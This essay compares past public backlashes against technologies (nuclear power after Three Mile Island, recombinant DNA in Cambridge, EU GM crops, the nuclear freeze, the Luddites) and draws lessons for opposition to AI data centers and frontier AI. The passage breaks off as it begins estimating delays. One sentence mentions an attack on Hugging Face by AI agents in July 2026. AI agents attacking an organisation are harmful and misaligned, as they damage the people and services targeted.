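American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, because demand for electricity had slowed and plants had become much more expensive. Many people see nuclear power as the clearest case of a public backlash that stopped a technology, because utilities ordered no new reactors for more than two decades after the accident. Opponents did add to the industry's difficulties, and the accident probably helped to end some projects that utilities had already started.

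### A boom that ended before the accident

Nuclear power began with broad public support. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the US nuclear regulator, cites a 1956 poll in which 69% of respondents had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community. Utilities were less keen, since coal and oil were cheap. To win them over, General Electric offered in 1963 to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, and expected to lose money on it. Westinghouse made similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts, but the offers set off a rush of orders. By the late 1960s manufacturers were designing reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had experience running one larger than 200.

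In early 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast more than 1,000 reactors by 2000. The Arab oil embargo that autumn hurt utilities' finances, although it at first seemed likely to help the nuclear industry. It raised the price of fuel for their non-nuclear plants and worsened inflation, which made borrowing more expensive. A recession then slowed the growth in demand for electricity. By late 1975, utilities had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they were building or planning.

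The table groups annual figures from the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. A full-power licence roughly marks a reactor's completion.

| Period | Ordered | Cancelled | Licensed for full power | Operable at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–69 | 81 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| 1970–73 | 115 | 7 | 26 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 15 | 55 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 17 | 70 |
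| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 69 |
| 1980–84 | 0 | 54 | 19 | 87 |
| 1985–89 | 0 | 7 | 28 | 111 |
| 1990–99 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 104 |

Reactor orders fell from 42 in 1973 to four in 1975. But utilities finished many of the plants they had begun, so the number of working reactors kept rising for more than a decade after the accident and peaked at 112 in 1990. Nuclear power's share of American electricity grew from 11% in 1979 to 19% in 1990. Judged only by the power it supplied, the industry was expanding in those years, even though it received no new orders.

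### The accident and the polls

On March 28, 1979, the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island overheated after a series of mistakes and oversights. About half of it melted, but it took engineers years to establish this. The plant did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten its neighbours' health, but officials gave residents conflicting information, and the governor advised some of them to leave. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown that a utility covers up, had opened twelve days before the accident.

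Public support for nuclear power fell sharply, then partly recovered. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reports that in Harris polls of Americans, supporters of building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point just after it. Their lead had grown to 19 points by August. It disappeared for a time in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and stood at 12 points in January 1980.

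Some of the shift against nuclear power came before the accident. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support*, support stayed well above 50% until the accident, but HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a 1976 poll in which only 48% favored more plants and 31% opposed them. Opinion on local plants had changed even more by October 1978, when Harris found that Americans opposed having one in their community by 56% to 35%, a sharp reversal from previous years. The answers had hardly changed when CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident.

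Few people wanted to abandon nuclear power after the accident. In polls, 67% to 75% supported a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, while no more than 20% wanted to close all existing plants and build no more. Opposition could vary by 40 percentage points depending on how much assurance of safety a question offered. Americans had similar views on advanced AI in 2025, with broad support for a pause until it is proven safe but little for a permanent ban.

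Resources for the Future was too optimistic when it concluded in 1980 that public support for nuclear power had survived the accident. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy* reports that less than 30% of Americans favored building new plants even in the years before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Differences between the polls' questions may explain part of the drop. Still, opinion seems to have worsened in the early 1980s without another major accident, while many utilities were abandoning expensive, half-built plants.

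### Did the accident end nuclear building?

The usual argument is that the accident led regulators to impose rules that made reactors unaffordable. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, argues that delays and costs rose so steeply for plants then under construction that the United States stopped building them. In a working paper, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) also blame the accident for halting the growth of the American reactor fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths.

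In 1978, before the accident, the Department of Energy cut its forecast to at most 500 reactors by 2000, and perhaps only about 200. But Poberejsky and Gex describe the country as on its way to 1,000 by that year. To the extent that their estimate depends on this older goal, they attribute to the accident the loss of reactors that officials had already stopped expecting.

The energy researchers Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey (2013) calculate that utilities had made 40% of all their reactor cancellations before the accident. The federal figures in the table are similar, with 53 of 124 cancellations before 1979. In an earlier article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman add that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973.

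Slower growth in demand is a large part of their explanation. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year in the 1960s, but by only about 3% a year from the late 1970s. Utilities normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. They had 35% more in 1975, and at least 30% more in every year until 1984. Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, for reasons unrelated to the accident. A utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 15%, for example, would have owed $300 million in interest for each year of delay on a plant it might not need.

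This evidence explains why orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, but not the 71 cancellations from 1979 onwards. The accident probably contributed to some of those by raising costs and delaying construction. It might also have stopped utilities from ordering again once conditions improved. Koomey thinks other obstacles would have been enough to stop them anyway, including a 1978 law that let independent companies compete to supply electricity, making it harder for utilities to pass the cost of a failed project on to customers. Nobody can test what would have happened without the accident. One industry leader told a reporter that no utility executive would order a reactor "unless he wanted to be certified or committed", but by then utilities had several good reasons not to order one.

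### Why plants became so expensive

If regulation caused most of the rise in costs, opponents who had campaigned for stricter rules could claim a large part in the industry's decline. Costs rose a lot, and so did construction times. Pielke writes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while similar reactors routinely took 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s.

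*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) tried to separate the causes of rising construction costs. It first looked at the "overnight" cost of 107 American plants, which is the cost of building a plant excluding interest. This cost rose by about 115% each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. It also rose within each of the four main reactor designs, although engineers usually expect each additional plant of the same design to be cheaper.

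The researchers then divided the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared their costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect expenses, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. Physical parts and the labor to install them accounted for the rest. According to a federal database from the time, the causes of the indirect costs included new safety rules, designs that changed during construction, inspections and low morale among workers.

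Eash-Gates and colleagues measured the effect of safety rules more directly by studying the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in during an accident. They attribute about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections that interrupted construction, another 30% or so to research and redesign, and most of the rest to declining performance on site. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of management problems such as missing tools and crews getting in each other's way.

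That 30% does not measure the full cost of regulation. Some redesigns also had safety aims, and the researchers counted new paperwork requirements partly under research. The containment building is also only a small part of a plant's cost. But poor management clearly added costs of its own, and some companies coped much better than others under the same federal rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* cites the second reactor at St. Lucie, Florida, which its owner completed in six years even though it was under construction at the time of the accident.

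Comparing countries could show how much of the problem was specific to the United States. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs all the reactors. They concluded that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive over time.

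Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, strongly disagree. They object that overnight costs leave out interest, a large expense for a ten-year project. They also argue that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility without an independent audit.

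Both sides accept that Three Mile Island raised American costs. If Koomey and colleagues are right, reactors also became more expensive in countries that had no comparable accident, so American regulation can't be the whole explanation. But costs rose unusually fast in the United States, which suggests that regulation, a fragmented industry or both made the problem worse there. Opponents of nuclear power probably caused a substantial part of the increase, though less than they or the industry's defenders tend to claim.

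### How a protected industry lost control

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used nuclear power to explain why government policy can stay much the same for years and then change suddenly. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their best-known book, contrasts the Americans of 1955, who expected atomic electricity "too cheap to meter", with those two decades later, who thought nuclear power dangerous and somehow devious. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* sets out a later version of the theory, in which the same institutions produce many small adjustments and a few radical changes, partly because decision-makers have limited attention.

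Politicians can't follow every subject, so they leave most to specialists. In the 1950s a small group of officials, members of Congress, manufacturers and utilities largely controlled nuclear policy. Political scientists call such a group a policy subsystem. It can last for decades as long as outsiders see the subject as technical and the results as good.

Nuclear power gradually lost that favorable image. A dispute over fallout from weapons tests had made the public fear even low doses of radiation. In the late 1960s critics objected to the hot water that plants released into rivers and lakes, and then to the radiation that plants emitted in normal use. In the early 1970s the popular press began covering a technical argument over emergency cooling systems, and the public learned that experts disagreed about how to prevent a meltdown. By one estimate, press coverage of nuclear power grew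 by 400% between 1972 and 1976.

Opponents who had little influence inside the circle then looked for other places to challenge nuclear power, which Baumgartner and Jones call venues. In 1971 environmental groups won a court case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The ruling made the Atomic Energy Commission review environmental effects much more thoroughly for every plant under construction or awaiting a licence. Lawyers used licensing hearings to question the industry's engineers at length. States passed their own restrictions, and state rate commissions, which decide what utilities can charge, could refuse to let a utility pass the cost of a badly managed plant on to customers.

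Each new venue brought in people with different priorities. A judge might care mainly about whether an agency had followed the law, and a rate commissioner about household bills. Their decisions attracted more coverage, which made the industry look worse and encouraged others to join in. In *Subsystem collapse*, Hudson quotes Baumgartner and Jones on the result, a change that gives "interests not generally supportive of the involved industry" a critical role in policymaking. In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

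The theory explains this loss of political control better than it explains the loss of orders. Utilities placed a record number of orders in 1972 and 1973, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and while the industry's image was getting worse. They stopped ordering when demand slowed. But by then opponents had many more ways to delay a project, and high interest rates made every delay more expensive. The industry might have survived either problem more easily without the other.

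### Shoreham

Opponents could fight a single project in several venues, as they did with the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York. After Three Mile Island, officials agreed on the need for better plans to protect people near reactors. In August 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ruled that it would not license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. But it could not force states or counties to prepare one, and the Senate had narrowly rejected proposals to let it write plans for states that refused. Walker reports that the industry and many members of Congress had warned that such a rule would give state and local governments an effective veto.

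Suffolk County, where the Long Island Lighting Company was building Shoreham, used that veto. Roads off the island lead towards New York City, and in 1983 the county decided that it could not evacuate residents safely. It refused to take part in emergency planning, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company finished the plant in the mid-1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion but could run it only for low-power tests.

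The commission eventually bypassed the county by changing its rules so that it could accept an emergency plan from the utility alone, and it gave Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989. By then the utility had settled with the state, agreeing to give up the plant in return for higher electricity rates. It closed Shoreham for good two months after getting the licence. Federal permission to run the plant was not enough, because New York controlled the rates the utility needed to stay solvent. Long Island's residents paid for most of a plant that never operated commercially.

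This happened to few other plants. The commission granted about 50 full-power licences after 1979, mostly in places where local officials cooperated. Massachusetts also refused to take part in emergency planning for the Seabrook plant in neighbouring New Hampshire, but New Hampshire's governor supported the plant, and it opened in 1990. A county's refusal was much more effective when the state government agreed with it.

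### France and Sweden

France kept building reactors through the same years. In 1974, after the oil embargo, its government decided to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power, and the state-owned utility, Électricité de France, built more than 50 reactors to a few standard designs. French opponents held some very large protests, but they had fewer institutions to appeal to than Americans did, because one government controlled the utility, the permits and the finance. Their campaign against a planned plant at Plogoff, in Brittany, succeeded only when a new president cancelled the project in 1981.

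Lower costs don't fully explain why France persisted with nuclear power. Koomey and colleagues argue that the real total was €106 billion including interest, and that the official figures Lovering used leave out about a third of it. France benefited from standard designs, and it needed reactors more than the United States, which had plenty of coal. But its government was also willing to bear costs that American utilities had to justify to lenders and rate commissions.

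Sweden voted to give up nuclear power but kept most of it. In March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, it held a referendum in which all three options called for an eventual end to nuclear power. Parliament then set a deadline of 2010 but allowed utilities to finish the reactors they had started, for a total of twelve. The government closed two of them, at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. In 2010, parliament voted to allow new reactors at existing sites. American utilities never faced a national ban but stopped ordering reactors, so the strictness of a law can be a poor guide to how much a backlash will change.

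### The return of public support

American support took decades to recover and did not rise steadily. Common Dreams (2016) reports that in March 2016, Gallup found majority opposition to nuclear energy for the first time since it began asking in 1994, with 54% against. Republican support had fallen by 15 points in a year. By March 2025, 61% of Americans told Gallup they favored nuclear energy, close to its record high. Bisconti (2022), in *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy*, found a similar recovery and links it to concern about climate change and energy supplies. Her firm has private-sector sponsors, but Gallup's results show the same trend.

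Better performance may also have helped. Soon after Three Mile Island, utility executives set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate each other's plants, because they realised an accident at one could ruin them all. It relied on peer pressure, which one scholar described as "management by embarrassment". American reactors produced 58% of their maximum output in 1979 and 88% in 2003. Safety records improved too, although in 1987 regulators found operators routinely sleeping on duty at a plant in Pennsylvania.

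People remain less willing to live near a reactor, although fewer object to one than to a local data center. But Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* describes repeated surveys in which neighbours of existing plants supported them, though people who strongly dislike nuclear power are presumably less likely to move near one.

Public support has not brought back large-scale construction. Eash-Gates and colleagues count only two American projects begun between the 1990s and 2020. The owners of one, in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The expected cost of the other, at Vogtle in Georgia, had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. Workers at these sites installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assume, perhaps partly because they lacked training. A country that stops building something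 for a generation can lose skills that a change in public mood does not restore.

Demand for AI has helped to revive Three Mile Island. The plant's undamaged first reactor restarted in 1985 and closed in 2019, 15 years before its licence was due to expire, according to Physics Today. In 2024 its owner agreed to reopen it and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centers.

### What carries over to AI

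Baumgartner and Jones's account fits the backlash against data centers well. Until recently, developers, utilities and local officials could settle most projects without much public attention. As data centers' image worsened, opponents took the issue to county boards, ballots, governors and rate commissions. The account fits the training of AI models less well, because training requires no such licence as the one every reactor needed, which gave opponents a hearing where they could contest it.

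Shoreham suggests that the rules adopted after an accident can matter more than the accident's effect on public opinion. Americans' views of local nuclear plants hardly changed after Three Mile Island, but the emergency planning rule gave a county new power over a $5 billion project. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 also seems to have had little effect on the polls. It could still affect developers if officials respond with a rule that requires them to get someone else's cooperation, such as a state's approval of their emergency plans.

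Timing helps AI's opponents less than it helped opponents of nuclear power. Many reactors took more than a decade to build, so regulators had time to change the rules during construction, and interest on the debt accumulated. Data centers are built much faster, so a developer with a permit has a good chance of opening one before the politics change again.

The most important physical difference is that a reactor has to be within reach of its customers, while a data center can be in another country. When opponents blocked a reactor on Long Island, a reactor abroad couldn't supply the electricity instead. The utility could burn more fossil fuel, but nuclear power lost the business. An AI developer can train a model in Texas or the United Arab Emirates, if it can get chips and electricity there, and serve customers in New York over the internet. Blocking a data center may therefore affect AI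 much less than blocking a reactor affected nuclear power.

Demand differs just as much. In the late 1970s American utilities had more generating capacity than they needed, so many saved money by cancelling reactors. AI developers are short of computing capacity, so a developer that loses a site has good reason to pay more for another. That could change if AI revenue disappointed investors or borrowing became much more expensive. Companies would then have their own reasons to abandon projects, and public backlash could help end construction that it had previously only delayed.

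## What did other backlashes stop, and how long did they last?

Other backlashes have mostly stopped less than people remember. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some genetic experiments for seven months. European governments approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops for nearly six years. The American campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals won millions of votes in the early 1980s but never got a freeze. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, failed to keep the machines out of the mills. None of the four backlashes ended a technology, but the first two led to rules that have lasted for decades.

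| | Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | GM crops, European Union | Nuclear freeze, United States | Luddites, England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harvard's plan for a special laboratory, 1976 | Unlabelled GM soya from America, 1996 | Arms build-up and a failed treaty, 1980–81 | Pay cuts and machinery, 1811 |
| Means of pressure | Hearings and a council vote | Campaigns, supermarkets, ministers who blocked approvals | Marches, ballot measures, Congress | Breaking machines |
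| Research or use | Research, but only the riskier experiments | Use, though field trials then fell by 76% | Neither, though Congress limited one missile | Use, in a few places |
| Length of halt | Seven months | Nearly six years | No halt | Brief and local |
| Where the activity went | New York and California | The United States and other countries | It continued | Other mills and towns |
| What outlived the anger | A city law and a biohazard committee | Strict approval rules | Possibly an arms treaty | Very little |

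### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

Scientists were the first to worry about recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biologist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a federal bioethics commission, reports no known breach of this voluntary pause. The pause ended after 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to draft safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, adopted the draft almost immediately as interim rules and issued full guidelines in June 1976.

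The public became involved when Harvard wanted to build a high-containment laboratory for gene-splicing research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes how a local weekly ran the cover line "Biohazards at Harvard" and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing. On July 7, 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months. *Current Opinion* (1976), by the activist group Science for the People, which wanted a much wider halt, complained that the vote covered only experiments in the two most hazardous NIH categories. Other gene-splicing work continued at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

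The council also set up a review board of residents with no background in biological research. According to Cambridge Day, they included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In February 1977 the council made almost all of the board's recommendations law. Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

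The halt did little damage to science. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, predicted that many top researchers would leave Cambridge. But *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban* (Mcginn, 1976) found that after five months the halt had directly affected only one Harvard researcher, Tom Maniatis, who had moved his work to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Harvard MCB's *Tom Maniatis* reports that he then went to the California Institute of Technology, where he had probably the most productive years of his career, and returned to Harvard after several years away.

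The national guidelines probably held up more research than the city did. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist, took a team to a British germ warfare establishment for a month to try to make human insulin in bacteria. The page for DNA Learning Center's interview with him, *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, attributes the trip to the moratorium. But Gilbert went in August 1978, 18 months after the Cambridge halt ended, so the federal containment rules are a better explanation. His team failed, which Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, blames on a contaminated tube. That summer a rival group at the new company Genentech and the City of Hope hospital in California succeeded with a different technique, using synthetic DNA, which faced looser restrictions.

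National legislation seemed inevitable in early 1977. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over a few years, but none became law, and fear of the research faded in the early 1980s as evidence of its safety accumulated. The oversight bodies took on new work. NIH's advisory committee moved on to gene therapy and had considered 149 proposals by the end of 1996. When Biogen announced plans for a Cambridge facility in 1980, the city council revived its review board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben 1980). Cambridge is now the centre of the American biotechnology industry. Clear local rules may have reassured companies, but many would have come anyway to be near MIT.

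Even a successful set of rules can fail to cover a serious danger. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks the debate focused on accidents and left out deliberate misuse of the technique.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europeans began to turn against GM crops in 1996, when GM soya from America arrived unlabelled and mixed with ordinary beans. Earlier that year the British government had admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably spread to people, so people had little trust in official assurances about food. By 1999 large British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

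The European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend applications until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and traceability, according to ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*. No law imposed the halt, and the EU denied that it existed. But a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that there had been a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. August 2003 is when the panel was set up. Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* dates the first new approval, for a pest-resistant sweetcorn, to May 19, 2004.

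The governments had stopped approvals for sale, but research declined too. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) counts 1,687 notifications of field trials between 1991 and 2001. Trials remained legal throughout, yet annual notifications fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001. *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, a journal article copied by the campaign group GMWatch, gives 254 notifications in 1998, 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002, compared with 900 to 1,100 a year in the United States. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because American developers had to notify every year while one European notification covered 2.6 years on average. But American trials were increasing while European trials declined.

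Money is the most likely link between approvals and research. A GM plant takes 8 to 12 years to develop, and field trials are a long and expensive step towards approval, so a company has little reason to pay for them if it may never sell the seeds. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that 22% of respondents to a survey for the European Commission gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling GM research. Others blamed low public acceptance or an uncertain market. The NZ Herald reports that 61% of private companies had cancelled projects. Reports also give a cancellation figure of 39%, but they disagree about whether it covers all respondents or only universities and research institutes.

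Large multinational companies ran 65% of the European trials and could easily work elsewhere. Menrad warned that they would if the moratorium lasted, and in 2012 the German company BASF announced that it was moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing Europe's lack of acceptance of the technology. European governments kept GM crops out of most European fields but did little to reduce their use elsewhere. Farmers worldwide planted 58.7 million hectares of GM crops in 2002, while Spain, the main European grower, had 25,000. Europe also kept importing GM soya for animal feed.

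The halt may also have affected research outside Europe. UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* quotes the economist David Zilberman, who links Europe's 1998 halt, and its influence on regulators elsewhere, to a fall in new crops with better nutrition or other improved qualities. An industry body partly funded his study. The halt may not explain the whole fall, because Lheureux and Menrad report that European trials of such crops had been declining since 1995, and that American trials declined too. High production costs probably account for some of the fall.

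Medical biotechnology largely avoided the backlash against GM crops. A 2002 European survey found strong support for medical uses of biotechnology but little for its use in food, according to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*. Patients could see how a new drug helped them, while the first GM crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies.

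European law has only recently begun to relax. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament announced new rules under which plants with limited genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as ordinary plants (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). The change will apply two years after the law takes effect, which means 2028 at the earliest, about 30 years after approvals stopped (The Brussels Times, *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*). Plants with more complex changes will still need authorisation, and individual countries will still be able to ban growing them.

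### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her idea spread after the Senate failed to ratify the SALT II arms treaty and President Ronald Reagan began a large military build-up. Up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982. Voters approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that voted on them that year. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected one a few months later.

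The superpowers kept building weapons. American missiles began arriving in Western Europe in November 1983, despite huge protests there too. Congress limited the new MX missiles to 50, half of what Reagan wanted, but many members objected to their cost and vulnerability rather than to nuclear weapons in general. Weapons research also expanded. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against missiles. Some historians see it partly as his answer to the freeze campaign. In 1984 Walter Mondale ran for president in support of a freeze and lost 49 states.

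Reagan then became more conciliatory. In a January 1984 speech he called for dialogue with the Soviet Union, and in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues that public pressure pushed Reagan into negotiating. The political scientist Beth Fischer puts more weight on Reagan's fear of accidental war, especially after a NATO exercise in November 1983 that seems to have alarmed Soviet leaders. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who took power in 1985.

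The dates don't settle the argument. Reagan had proposed eliminating this class of missile in November 1981, before the American campaign peaked but after mass protests in Europe. Many people at the time saw the offer as propaganda that the Soviet Union was bound to refuse. The protesters probably made it harder for Reagan to avoid arms talks altogether, but an agreement needed a Soviet leader who would accept it. By the time such a leader took office, the campaign had lost most of its strength. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

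### The Luddites

The Luddites began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811, when war had damaged trade and employers were cutting pay. Stocking makers broke the knitting frames of employers who undercut the usual rates or made shoddy goods, and often spared the rest. Within a year they had destroyed about 1,000 frames. Workers in Yorkshire attacked machines that finished woollen cloth, and workers in Lancashire attacked power looms.

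The machine-breakers had few lawful alternatives, since most had no vote and unions were illegal. The Yorkshire cloth finishers had asked Parliament to enforce an old law against one of the machines, but Parliament repealed the law in 1809. The government responded to the attacks by sending about 12,000 troops and making machine-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

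Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay for a time, but the machines spread. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* cites figures showing that the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then most of the county's 3,378 shearmen had no work or only part-time work. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later. Attacks could still drive a factory out of a town. In 1816 men destroyed more than 50 machines at John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough, and he moved production to Devon, where he had already bought a mill.

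### Two theories of how long anger lasts

The economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention in his 1972 article *Up and Down with Ecology*. At first, only specialists care about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who are confident that someone can fix the problem. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Interest declines as some people get discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals. But agencies and laws created during the alarm usually survive and continue to have some effect.

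In 1995, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. His model describes what people want from the government, not how much attention they pay. In the model, R = P* − P, where P* is the amount of a policy the public wants, P is the amount it already has, and R is its demand for more. If the government does more, P rises and R falls, even when P* hasn't changed. Wlezien tested this with surveys that asked Americans whether the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount. When defence spending rose, support for further increases fell, and he found a similar pattern for a group of social programmes.

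The freeze campaign fits the thermostat model fairly well. More than half of Americans thought their country spent too little on defence in 1980, but fewer than a third thought so in 1982, once Reagan's build-up was under way. When he later began negotiating, people who wanted more arms control had less to demand. The campaign also fits Downs's cycle, since it lost momentum before there was any treaty.

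The theories make different predictions about what happens after governments act on AI. Suppose Congress made data centers pay for all the grid upgrades they need. Wlezien's model predicts that fewer people would then call for further rules on electricity costs, even if they disliked data centers as much as before. If a later Congress repealed the law, the demand would return. Downs's cycle predicts that attention would fade whether or not the law was repealed, perhaps once people saw how much tax revenue restrictions cost them, but that any new agency would keep operating.

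A law that sounds strict but changes little would be a better test. Under Downs's theory, the anger could subside anyway. Under Wlezien's, people would keep asking for more as long as they noticed their bills still rising. They may not notice, because most people follow policy only loosely. Wlezien's evidence also comes from spending, where "more" and "less" are easier to understand than the details of a safety rule. His model doesn't predict how salient an issue will be, so both theories could be right if, for example, Americans wanted stricter AI rules for twenty years but voted on other issues.

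Neither theory explains why Europe's GM rules lasted so long. To keep the rules, opponents of GM crops needed only enough EU governments to block a change, which took much less effort than getting them passed. A restriction can therefore outlast the anger that produced it if the law is hard to amend.

### Choosing cases because people resisted

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, draws on three case studies of technologies that people held back despite strong incentives to pursue them. The first is geoengineering, which could cool the planet and be worth trillions of dollars a year. Climate scientists and activists have largely prevented tests of it. The others are nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. No company ran a challenge trial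 for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods.

The study attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially when regulations back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would lose its standing as well as pay a fine. Regulators also have more reason to refuse than to approve, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. And when people can't use a technology, its developers don't get the practice that leads to cheaper and better designs. The collapse of European GM trials supports this point, although AI Impacts lists GM crops only as a plausible case that it hasn't investigated.

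According to the study, these arguments are less certain than they sound, mainly because it's often unclear who would have profited. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, is cleaner air for everyone, so a company that gave up on it may not have been strongly tempted to continue. AI developers, by contrast, expect to make a great deal of money themselves. The study also describes it as very uncertain whether limits on the use of AI would slow the development of dangerous systems, since a company might improve them without releasing them widely.

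A more general problem is that cases tend to be chosen for their outcome or their fame. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* set out to collect examples in which someone held back, so its cases can show how resistance succeeds but not how often. People who consider AI unstoppable choose failures instead. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* describes how they cite the hand weavers' defeat as proof that resistance is hopeless, an argument it considers misleading. The four cases in this section have a similar bias, because all of them became famous. They leave out protests that ended after a few meetings and restrictions that took effect without much of a fight.

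Such a list can miss cases like in vitro fertilisation, where research moved elsewhere without a dramatic halt. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the US government refused to fund research on it. Cook-Deegan reports that the work moved to private clinics that relied on patients' fees, and that congressional analysts concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing it. The displacement was as clear as in any of the famous cases, and it left officials less able to monitor the research.

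A fairer estimate would start with every technology that a majority opposed at some point and record what happened to each, but nobody seems to have compiled such a list. Until someone does, comparing places is more informative. American and European researchers worked on the same GM crops in the same years, often for the same companies, and field trials collapsed only where governments had stopped approving the resulting crops.

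## How much could the backlash slow frontier AI?

The fights over data centers will probably delay frontier AI by a few weeks, mostly in 2028. If most of the projects at risk slipped by a year, the delay might reach about three months. Opponents can do little to slow progress in 2027, because companies have already started building most of the capacity due that year. The delay would grow if states refused permits for several years or if investors lost confidence.

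### From a blocked site to a training run

A blocked data center site slows frontier development only if the developer, or the cloud company it rents from, can't find a replacement in time and the resulting shortage of computing power cuts into training rather than service to customers.

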